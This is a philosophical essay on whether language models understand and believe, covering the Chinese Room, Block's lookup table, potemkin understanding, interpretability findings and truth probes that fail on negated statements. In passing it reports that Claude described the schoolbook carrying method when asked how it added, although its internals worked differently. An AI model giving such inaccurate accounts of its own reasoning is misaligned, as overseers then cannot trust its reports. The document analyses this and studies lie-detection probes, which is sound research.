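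An obvious objection is that Fodor's account may be wrong about human belief. They reply that it could still describe a simpler kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief". Finding that models have F-beliefs would then be a discovery about them and not just a new definition. But someone who denies that models have beliefs may accept that they have F-beliefs. The dispute is then about whether the simpler state counts as mental. Calling it a real kind doesn't settle that, since the states of a thermostat may form a real kind too. The view also needs evidence that models have F-beliefs, and most of that evidence would have to come from inside them. It is easier to defend than the Whole Hog Thesis partly because its conclusion is conditional on this evidence. It also doesn't imply that models are on a par with people.

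### The atomist's reply

Cappelen and Dever imagine an atomist called Adam who accepts that Claude answered a question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows what the capital is. They reply that right answers are how people find out what others know. Otherwise, exams would be pointless, and so would going back for more advice to a friend who correctly named the director of *Pierrot le Fou*. Other ways of telling what someone knows are no different in principle. If a man opens a safe at the first attempt, he probably knows the combination, but this inference also relies on the kind of link between action and knowledge that Adam rejects.

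Adam may accept the link for people and reject it only for Claude. Cappelen and Dever call this special pleading unless he can give a reason for the difference. They add that Adam can't explain why Claude keeps being right, which makes its success a fluke. If Claude knows a lot of geography, we would expect it to get the capital of Portugal right too, and users can sensibly rely on it.

An intermediate theorist can answer both charges. The gaming problem is a reason to treat Claude differently, just as an examiner has reason to treat a class differently after learning that somebody leaked the exam paper. It gives more reason to doubt that Claude means what it says about itself than to doubt that it knows geography. Nor must Claude's correct answers be a fluke if it lacks knowledge, because training stored accurate information about capitals in its weights and taught it to produce the right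 item when asked. This explanation predicts the answer about Portugal as well as attributing knowledge to Claude does. Cappelen and Dever can ask how stored information that a system uses so flexibly differs from knowledge, and an atomist who can't say is only refusing to use the word. But the atomist can name a difference, for instance that a belief must stay stable when someone rephrases the question.

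Another difficulty is that "answer" has a weaker and a stronger sense. A railway timetable answers the question of when the train leaves, but it doesn't perform an action. Nearly everyone can accept that Claude answers in this weaker sense, but answering in this sense doesn't imply acting. In the stronger sense, to answer is to do something on purpose in response to a question. That does imply acting, but nobody can tell from the word "Madrid" alone that Claude has answered in this sense. Cappelen and Dever could reply that users do see purpose in a longer conversation, when Claude adjusts its suggestions to what they like. The argument would then depend on how well people detect purpose in a system trained to converse.

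The links are also uncertain, as Cappelen and Dever accept, so the conclusion is less certain than any one of them. If each step from answering to action, from action to intention and from intention to goals is 90% likely to hold given the previous ones, all three hold with a probability of $0.9^3$, or about 73%, even if it is certain that Claude answered. Cappelen and Dever would say that the parts support one another, so that evidence of goals also strengthens the case for action. That is true, but only if some of the evidence for goals is independent of the chain.

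### Evidence, functionalism and the octopus

Cappelen and Dever insist that they are arguing from evidence. They claim only that conversing well is a good sign of understanding, not that understanding consists in it. Their argument is easily mistaken for functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in connecting inputs, other states and behaviour.

They think this protects them from a famous group of thought experiments, including the Chinese Room, Blockhead and Bender and Koller's octopus. Each describes something that behaves as if it understood but supposedly doesn't. Even one possible case like this would be a problem if understanding were nothing more than behaving in the right way, but behaviour can be good evidence of understanding even if there are possible exceptions. Someone who sees Jones standing over a corpse with a knife should suspect him of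 murder. Everybody already knew that a person could stand there innocently, and that possibility alone is no reason to stop suspecting him.

Cappelen and Dever call the octopus example "a weird little story", and they also weigh the reactions of a few linguists and philosophers to it against the evidence of billions of conversations. They say a sceptic who wants to use the story has to identify what the octopus lacks, show that understanding requires it, and show that models lack it too.

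The reply is right about bare possibilities, but the octopus is more than a bare possibility, because Bender and Koller meant it to resemble a language model in the way it learns. Suppose the witness finds out that a film crew is working in the street where Jones is standing. Jones could still be guilty, but there is now a likely reason why someone would hold a knife over a body without having killed anyone. Similarly, if models learn as the octopus does, the story gives a likely reason why a model could use language convincingly without understanding it, and the reply about possibilities doesn't answer this. A better reply is that today's chatbots, unlike the octopus, have learned from more than form.

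Cappelen and Dever's rejection of functionalism protects them from the octopus argument, but it also exposes them to the gaming problem. A functionalist can say that if training produced internal states that function as beliefs, then it produced beliefs, even if developers were aiming at convincing text. Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour only as a sign, and how good a sign it is depends on what produced it.

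### "It's just autocomplete"

Sceptics often describe a chatbot in unflattering terms, such as the psychologist Gary Marcus's "autocomplete on steroids", and conclude that it can't understand anything. Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is woven cotton and linen, but it doesn't follow that it is only cotton and linen and has no value. Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy is one case of this, in which the "X" is predicting tokens.

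A more careful sceptic adds that text prediction explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that models understand them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that they don't. But the sceptic can avoid both options by describing the system's behaviour in neutral terms, for example by saying that it usually produces the name of the right city when someone types a question about a capital. Both sides can accept this description and then ask whether explaining the behaviour requires understanding. That leaves the objection from Grzankowski and colleagues that "it predicts text" explains too little.

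Cappelen and Dever use the horse Clever Hans to show how a simple mechanism can matter. Hans seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to small movements his trainer made when the taps reached the right number. Learning this was a good reason to stop saying that he could add. They then imagine Clever Mathematician, who proves theorems by watching an audience of colleagues. When their eyes light up, he continues the line he has started, and in this way he builds up lemmas and uses them in longer proofs. They think that at some point this is a way of doing mathematics. In their view, he differs from Hans because his ability is wider and more flexible, and language models are like him while ELIZA is like Hans.

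One can doubt that Clever Mathematician does the mathematics himself, since he could prove nothing without an audience of mathematicians. He is therefore a poor model for a chatbot that solves a new problem without guidance, which seems to have a better claim to the ability than he does. The lesson about mechanisms is still right. A mechanism counts against an ability only if it works just in special conditions, as Hans's did.

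### "It lacks a body"

Humanists say that models lack something that a mind requires. Cappelen and Dever call this exchange the Game of Lacks and give two standard replies. One is that a mind doesn't require the missing thing, and the best evidence for this is a human who lacks it. The other is that models do have it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form.

One version of the second reply looks like cheating. It reasons that if answering requires understanding, and Claude plainly answers, then Claude understands. This is legitimate when the evidence that Claude answers is stronger than the evidence that it lacks understanding. Suppose a detective has Smith's signed confession to shooting Jones, and someone objects that the killer must have owned a gun and most people in the area don't. The detective can reasonably conclude that Smith owned one. But if the only evidence against Smith were a debt to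 Jones, and searches of his house and the gun shops' records found nothing, the detective should reconsider whether Smith was the killer. How often Cappelen and Dever can use this reply therefore depends on how well the Observation Premise withstands the gaming problem.

One objection is that a mind needs a body. Shanahan has argued that nothing counts as having beliefs about the world unless it can update them appropriately in light of evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever admit that insisting on their starting point is less convincing here, because they infer belief rather than observe it. They reply instead that many people are dogmatic and update badly, yet still have beliefs, and that models do update. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble at random. It was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When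 they added that the marble was small, its confidence dropped to zero.

A sceptic will object that ChatGPT received only more text and never saw a marble. Cappelen and Dever reply that being told something is a way of learning about the world, and that people's contact with the world is also indirect, since it passes through their sense organs. They also argue that a thinker does not need several kinds of evidence to check against one another, because it can check doubtful testimony against further testimony. This last argument matters less for AI agents, because a system that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message no longer relies only on what people tell it.

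Their appeal to human variety is weaker than it looks. Models lack a body, senses, needs, a childhood among other people, and a continuous life. For each of these, there may well be a person who lacks it and still thinks, but no person lacks them all. Even if people can think without one of these things, that doesn't show that anything could think with none of them. The humanist would have to say which combinations are enough, and why, but the argument from individual cases doesn't answer this version of the objection.

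### "It lacks intentionality of its own"

Borg denies that models have original intentionality, the kind that isn't borrowed from anything else. She suggests it may therefore make no sense to say that they understand or think, at least if thinking involves original intentionality. Cappelen and Dever reply that the intentionality of much human thought is borrowed too. Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because she learned those words from people who already used them. Even her visual experiences have their content partly because evolution shaped her visual system to represent certain things. So either beliefs don't require original intentionality, or "original" covers cases like Alex's, in which case it covers models as well.

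The point about quarks shows that someone can borrow content and still believe something. The point about evolution doesn't work against Borg's notion. Evolution lies outside Alex, but it isn't about anything, so content that comes from it isn't derived from the aboutness of something else. Alex's perception may therefore have some original intentionality, and her borrowed thoughts could depend on it. To match this, models would need some content that they didn't get from people's words. Training that rewards a model when the programs it writes run correctly is a possible source, because what it selects for depends on what the programs do, not on what anyone has said about them. But people chose the reward and designed the programming language, so it is hard to say how much of the resulting content would be the model's own.

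## Understanding

Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that models understand questions, which many researchers would dispute. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described one camp that thought language models really understood language, though not yet as well as people do, and another that thought they had only learned which words go together. In a survey that year of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The result is now dated because chatbots no longer learn only from text. But even researchers who agreed completely about what the models could do might still have answered differently, because "understand" can mean several things.

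### What people call understanding

Suppose a cook tells an apprentice, "Don't add the lemon juice while the milk's hot." The apprentice understands what the cook meant if he realises that he should wait for the milk to cool, not leave the lemon juice out. He understands the words if he can tell lemon juice from other liquids and use "hot" and "milk" correctly in new sentences. He understands the reason if he knows that acid curdles milk and that heat speeds this up, and he will then keep vinegar away from the hot milk too, though nobody mentioned it. He may also experience a moment when it all makes sense.

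A person can have some of these without the others. An apprentice can follow the instruction without knowing the reason for it, and a food chemist can know the reason but misread what the cook wants. The experience of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone has the rest. People often feel that they understand how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it.

Bender and Koller define understanding narrowly, as getting from an expression to the speaker's intent. Lin credits models with functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but not with the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) define understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, and look for it in the models' internal workings. Searle (1980), in *Minds,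 Brains, and Programs*, denied that any computer understands anything just by running a program.

| Who | What a speaker meant | Command of words | Grasp of why | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, on systems trained only on form | No | No | No claim | No claim |
| Searle, on running a program | No | No | No | Not what the argument is about |
| Mitchell and Krakauer, on the models of 2022 | Not robustly | Fluent, but without human-like concepts | At most in traces | No claim |
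| Lin | In a functional sense | In a functional sense | In limited domains | No |
| Beckmann and Queloz | No claim | Something like it | In some tasks | No claim |
| Stone and Stojnić | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes | Yes | Yes | Set aside |

Whether a model has the experience of understanding depends on whether it is conscious, which the other arguments can leave aside.

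### The Chinese Room

Searle's main target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People say no when asked whether he ate the hamburger, though the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it understood the story.

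Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the batches contain a story and questions about it, and he is handing back answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English. The argument can be put in four steps:

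1. A person could do whatever a computer does in running a program, by following the same rules.
2. A person could follow the rules of a program that answers questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese.
3. So running such a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
4. So a computer does not understand Chinese merely because it runs the program.

Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands English better than French, and French better than German. But he thinks the computer's understanding is zero, like an adding machine's.

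According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders of the reply say that a subsystem within him would understand it. Searle objects that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

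Searle's answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing in him does. Suppose he memorised a chess program as rules for turning strings of digits into other strings. He could beat strong players without knowing that he was playing chess, and nobody could learn how good the program was by asking him about the game. Likewise, his ignorance of Chinese leaves open whether the procedure he carries out amounts to understanding. Searle can reply that winning at chess is only behaviour, whereas understanding is something more. He is also right that the systems reply offers no reason beyond good answers for thinking that the system understands. So neither the thought experiment nor the systems reply settles whether the system understands.

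A language model differs from Searle's Chinese room in where its rules come from. Schank's group wrote their program, whereas training produced the rules in a model's weights. Mollo and Millière argue that such a history can make internal states be about things, and the room as Searle describes it has no such history. A model also doesn't treat words as arbitrary shapes, since its embeddings reflect how words are related.

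None of this would change Searle's mind, because he meant the argument to cover every possible program. In principle, a person could do a model's arithmetic by hand. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so at one multiplication a second, a single token would take more than 5,500 years. This impracticality doesn't refute the argument, but the argument relies on our finding it obvious that the process involves no understanding, and that reaction is hard to trust when nobody can picture the process. Searle allows that a machine could think if it had causal powers equal to a brain's, but we can't tell whether a model has those powers unless somebody can say which ones matter.

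### The machine with a table

Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up its replies instead of composing them. Its table lists every possible conversation up to a certain length, each with a sensible next line. The machine finds the conversation so far and gives the line listed for it. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a version that controls a human body from numbered spreadsheets. At each moment, a computer finds the state of the body's senses in the first column, sends the body the movement in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. The body behaves exactly as it would have with its original brain. Nobody could build such a machine, because a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows $10^{150}$ strings of 50 words, and the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms.

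Block thought that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson's explanation is that everything it will ever do is written down in advance, so its later states don't depend on its earlier ones as a thinker's do. Pelczar replies that the machine does respond to its past, because which sheet is open depends on everything that has happened so far. He adds that a person would still have a mind even if a demon had written down, before that person's birth, everything their brain might do. Pelczar also argues that natural selection shaped brains for how they make bodies respond to events, so thinking consists in those responses and not in the wiring behind them.

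The demon example is less threatening than it looks, because the demon's notebook describes a brain organised to produce its responses. The spreadsheets describe no such brain, and their responses come only from whoever filled them in. The argument from evolution is open to the reply, which Pelczar considers, that cognition may have as much to do with how the brain produces behaviour as with the behaviour itself.

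The machine's real shortcoming is that its entries are independent of one another. It might contain one entry stating that lemon juice curdles hot milk and another stating that vinegar does too, but changing the first would leave the second as it was. An apprentice who understood the reason would change his mind about both. This suggests testing a system by altering one thing inside it and checking whether the answers that depend on it change together, which even a perfect conversation can't show. When researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer about the state capital changed to match. Models also do more than repeat what they have memorised, so they are closer to the room, with its finite set of rules, than to the table.

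### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Good performance can hide a lack of competence. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a system reads a short argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT scored nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the correct answer, and when they removed these cues, BERT did little better than chance. Poor performance can also hide competence. Models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as "str", "aw" and "berry" and never receive the individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception rather than of thought.

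They set out the argument from brittleness as follows:

1. A system that has a certain ability should succeed at any type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The system fails at a task of this type.
3. So the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and people should be less confident that the system has it.

Premise 1 is too strong as stated, because even people who have an ability fail when something interferes. A failure is weaker evidence against an ability when there is another good explanation for it. BERT's failure had no other good explanation, because the cues explained its success, which disappeared when they were removed.

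### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a more careful version of the argument. Exams work for people because people misunderstand in a limited number of ways. Someone who wrongly thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. So a few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone, are enough to tell who has understood. If models can misunderstand in ways people never do, they might pass the exam without understanding the concept.

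Let $f$ be a system's interpretation of a concept, which sorts examples and definitions into valid and invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A system has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages of legend, if it gets every question in the keystone $S$ right but has the wrong interpretation:

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly, by having it classify possible examples, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the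 ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly labelled them as not rhyming.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55, where 1 means no better than chance | About 27% |
| Produce | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The models differed a good deal. In producing examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%.

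These are high rates for anyone who can define the concept, but the study has no human scores to compare with the models'. Mancoridis and colleagues instead give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. That assumption is safe for rhyme schemes but less safe for psychological biases, where the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum and behavioural scientists supplied the right answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with an expert about whether a stranger's story shows it.

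The formal definition is also very strict. A single wrong answer makes $f$ different from $f^*$, so a poet who miscounts the syllables in one haiku would not understand haiku by this standard. The definition does not allow for a gap between competence and performance. The high failure rates are better evidence than the definition, because occasional slips would not explain them.

In another test, models wrote an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether it was one. On a scale from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. Models also made up questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered them and marked their own answers. Here o3-mini scored 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. Training in reasoning seems to have removed the first kind of inconsistency but not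 the second. All the models in the study are now old, so its figures don't describe current chatbots, but the study is still a good reason not to treat a correct definition as proof that a model can use the concept.

### People fail in patterned ways too

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know that it was Noah's ark. Earlier and smaller models often made the same mistake. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues think that in both cases the question triggers a familiar answer too quickly. They argue that such mistakes shouldn't settle whether models can reason, since nobody concludes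 from the Moses question that people can't.

Millière and Buckner report a closer parallel between people and models, which are both more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. Models are also less confident about the problems that take people longer. Some evidence from inside models suggests that they can have a general mechanism for syllogisms (arguments such as the one about Socrates being mortal), which their knowledge of the world sometimes overrides.

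Comparison with people can excuse a model's failure when there is evidence that the model has the ability and that something is interfering with it. People who fall for the Moses question can say who built the ark when asked directly. If a model also succeeds once the distraction is removed, its failure is one of performance rather than ability. This reasoning doesn't apply to BERT, which succeeded only when the distraction was there to help it. The comparison also gives little reason to excuse mistakes that people with the ability never make, such as explaining a rhyme scheme and then immediately writing lines that don't rhyme. Those mistakes might still come from an unfamiliar kind of ability, but human failures are no evidence of that. At most, the comparison shows that a particular failure doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding.

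### Understanding inside the models

Beckmann and Queloz describe three levels of understanding, each tied to something researchers can look for inside a model. In conceptual understanding, a single feature represents different appearances of one thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and that reached its highest activations only for that bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude said that it was the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects features in ways that match the facts, for example by linking the bridge to San Francisco, and can track changes, as Othello-GPT tracks its board. Principled understanding replaces a list of facts with the rule behind them.

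Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on sums that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. In this arithmetic 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on all others, much like Block's table. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all new sums right. By switching off parts of the network, the researchers showed that a general method had gradually formed alongside the memorised answers, which training then removed.

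The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating, so the wrapping around happens by itself. To choose an answer to $a + b$, it in effect gives each candidate $c$ a score, adding up several circles that turn at different speeds $k$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

For this sum, the right answer, 13, gets the maximum of 1 from every circle, and no other answer does well on all of them. With $k = 1$ alone, 12 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13, but it scores −0.61 on a circle with $k = 40$, which rules it out. The number 30 scores 0.99 on that circle but only 0.59 on the first.

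This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that prediction can produce only memorised answers or shallow associations. It is less clear that the network grasps why the answers are correct. A pocket calculator also gets every sum right by a compact method, and Searle used an adding machine as his example of something that understands nothing. Beckmann and Queloz can point out that the network learned its method rather than being given it. But someone who understood this arithmetic could switch to sums that wrap around at 114, and the trained network can't. Beckmann and Queloz recognise this limit and call such understanding "crystallized", as opposed to the "fluid" kind that finds a new principle when a new problem requires it.

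Full-sized models also add by unusual methods. In the study that traced the step from Dallas to Texas, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, while another works out that the last digit is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. If the answer is close to 92 and ends in 5, it must be 95. But when they asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

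So Claude's account did not describe what it had done. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from texts that explain it, and learned to add separately. The mismatch shows that a model's explanation is weak evidence about how it reached an answer. It doesn't show that Claude fails to understand addition, because people do something similar when they see at once that 36 and 59 make 95 and then justify it by carrying. The mismatch also helps explain potemkins, because if explaining something and doing it depend on different mechanisms, either can fail while the other works.

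According to Beckmann and Queloz, a single model contains sophisticated mechanisms alongside crude shortcuts. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules are enough. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask whether a model understands in general, and we have to ask which mechanisms or shortcuts it uses for a given task. Brittle performance on one task would then be little evidence about how the model handles another.

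### The mathematics of 2026

Models have now proved major open theorems, and they can't have memorised proofs that nobody had found. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories begin by accepting that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reports that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest of these problems.

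The gaming problem hardly affects these proofs, because anyone with the training can check them. A sceptic could still suggest that the models try huge numbers of steps and keep the ones that work. In 1976 mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and nobody credited the computer with understanding maps. But people had devised that argument and left the routine checking to the computer. A model that devises the argument itself has to find promising steps among far too many to try, which takes sensitivity to how the parts of the problem are connected. Such proofs are strong evidence of mathematical competence, and good evidence of at least part of what people mean by grasping why something is so. They are not evidence that the model has any experience of understanding, and they are little evidence of how well it grasps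 what a worried user means.

A mathematician who sees why a theorem holds can usually identify which assumption the proof depends on, shorten the proof, and adapt its idea to a related problem. Testing models on these tasks would show more about how well they understand a proof than counting the theorems they have proved.

The declaration describes solving problems as a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, meaning the understanding of human mathematicians. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea, which others then discussed, simplified and taught. The signatories fear that a rapid supply of answers will break this link between solving problems and understanding. As 第一财经 (2026) reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告*, they hold that even correct and original ideas from AI will not come alive unless human mathematicians develop them. One signatory, Peter Scholze,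 had already said of an earlier declaration that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding, according to the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston making the same point in 1994. The signatories would have the same complaint even if a model understood its proof perfectly, so their declaration doesn't support eliminativism.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that the value of mathematics does lie in understanding, but that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and Nguyen expects that it may take a "village" to interpret what AI produces. If mathematicians understand the classification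 together, then a whole can understand something that none of its members does, as defenders of the systems reply claim about the Chinese room. But each of those mathematicians understands some of the proof, whereas the man in the room understands no Chinese.

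## Belief

People can understand a claim without believing it, and an encyclopedia can contain a claim without understanding or believing it. Shanahan once gave the example of Wikipedia, which records that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He thought that saying Wikipedia knows this is a figure of speech, and that the same is true of a bare language model. Storing facts is therefore not enough for belief, and neither is reliably producing a sentence, since actors reliably say lines they think are false.

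### What a belief has to do

Four features distinguish beliefs from stored information and habits of speech. Suppose Ana believes that it is raining. Her belief aims at truth, so it is mistaken if the sky is clear, and she should then give it up when she looks outside. It fits with her other beliefs, such as that the washing on the line is getting wet. It is stable, so her answers are consistent whether someone asks if it is wet or dry outside. It also guides her actions, such as taking an umbrella. An encyclopedia entry can be mistaken too, but correcting it doesn't change the other entries, and the encyclopedia doesn't act on it.

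Most beliefs are inactive most of the time. Ana believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network would hold such standing beliefs in its weights and its active judgements in its activations. This distinction helps answer an objection based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that nobody has a belief unless they can change it in response to strong counter-evidence. A chatbot's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it may seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that its activations do change when a user gives it evidence, so it could have active beliefs even if it has no standing ones. Even so, a chatbot that accepts a correction today and repeats the mistake in a new conversation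 tomorrow has not learned as a person would.

### Representations and dispositions to act

A representational account of belief requires an internal state that represents some fact, as states inside Othello-GPT represent the board. The state must also be of the right kind. A model could represent a flood in Paris as something that has happened, something to suppose for the sake of argument, or something to bring about, and only the first is a belief.

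Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act on those states. Nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of the two. They think the evidence for representation is strong, and they test it against five conditions taken from rival theories: that a state carries information, causes behaviour, takes part in recognisable reasoning, has a structure that mirrors what it represents, and was produced by a process of selection. Much of their evidence is of the kind that Othello-GPT provides. They add that Othello-GPT's training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, yet the model did just as well in games that began with that move, which it could not have done from memory.

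They leave the second question open. They cite experiments in which models played bargaining games. In one game, a player proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. An earlier ChatGPT model made higher offers if it had previously played the responder. That looks like planning around another player, though a system that imitates how people write about fairness might also produce a single shift in offers.

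Goldstein and Levinstein reached the same conclusion in their 2024 preprint and the 2026 journal version, but by 2026 they had better evidence of action and were a little more cautious about what it would prove. In the preprint, they relied mainly on games and stated in the introduction that a system with both representations and dispositions to act has beliefs and desires. In the journal version, they drop that sentence from the introduction and mention that there may be no definite fact about how our concepts apply to such unfamiliar systems. They also discuss coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails. They call this striking new evidence but give reasons for caution. One is that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up. This reason is weaker for agents that save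 notes and read them later.

### Four conditions for a belief

If models have beliefs, researchers need a way to recognise them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking for a mechanism that marks claims as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. It sets out four conditions, each of which a mechanism can meet to a greater or lesser degree. A candidate might be a direction in a model's activations that seems to mark truth, with the activations for "Umbrellas keep people dry" lying far along it.

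- Accuracy: the direction should mark this claim as true, along with most other settled facts that the model was in a position to learn.
- Coherence: it should mark "Umbrellas do not keep people dry" as false. It should also give the same result for "Umbrellas keep people dry and Paris is in France" as for the two halves in the opposite order.
- Uniformity: the same direction should work for other subjects, such as arithmetic or the locations of cities.
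- Use: the model should rely on it. Suppose a user is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If researchers push the activations for the claim about umbrellas towards "false", the model should switch to something like the newspaper.

The umbrella test is Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration of what success would look like, not an experiment they ran.

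The reason given for requiring accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, is that interpretation has to start somewhere. Someone learning an unknown language from its speakers has to assume that the speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can discover their errors later. The use condition is the hardest to test, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. Researchers can't tell how a change in belief should affect a model's answers unless they know something about what the model is trying to do.

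Uniformity is the least convincing as a condition on belief itself. A model might represent truth one way for cities and another for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would still have beliefs in some sense, and they include the condition partly because researchers would struggle to read those beliefs. A failure of uniformity therefore makes any beliefs harder to measure, but doesn't show that the model has none.

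### Probes that fail on "not"

The same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, had already found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a popular method failed the coherence condition badly. The method came from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, using thousands of statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained probes on some subjects and tested them on another, then on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about half the time. The ranges in the table cover three layers of the model.

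| Subject of the test | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% right | 37–41% right | 53–60% right |
| Companies | 72–77% right | 43–56% right | 57–63% right |

The probes did only a little better than chance, even after further training that included negated statements about the other subject and the original versions of the test statements.

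A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been wrong about a negated fact whenever it was right about the original, so it would have been right about roughly 18% of the negated facts. The probes' actual accuracy on negated scientific facts fell between 18% and guessing, which suggests that they mostly reacted to something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have fitted the training statements just as well, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed. Researchers can add negations to the training set, but they can't remove every such property, because they have to train on statements that everyone agrees about.

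Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid that restriction with a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of statements, each consisting of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. The probe outputs a number $p$ between 0 and 1 for each, and training reduces this penalty:

$$\left(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right)^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

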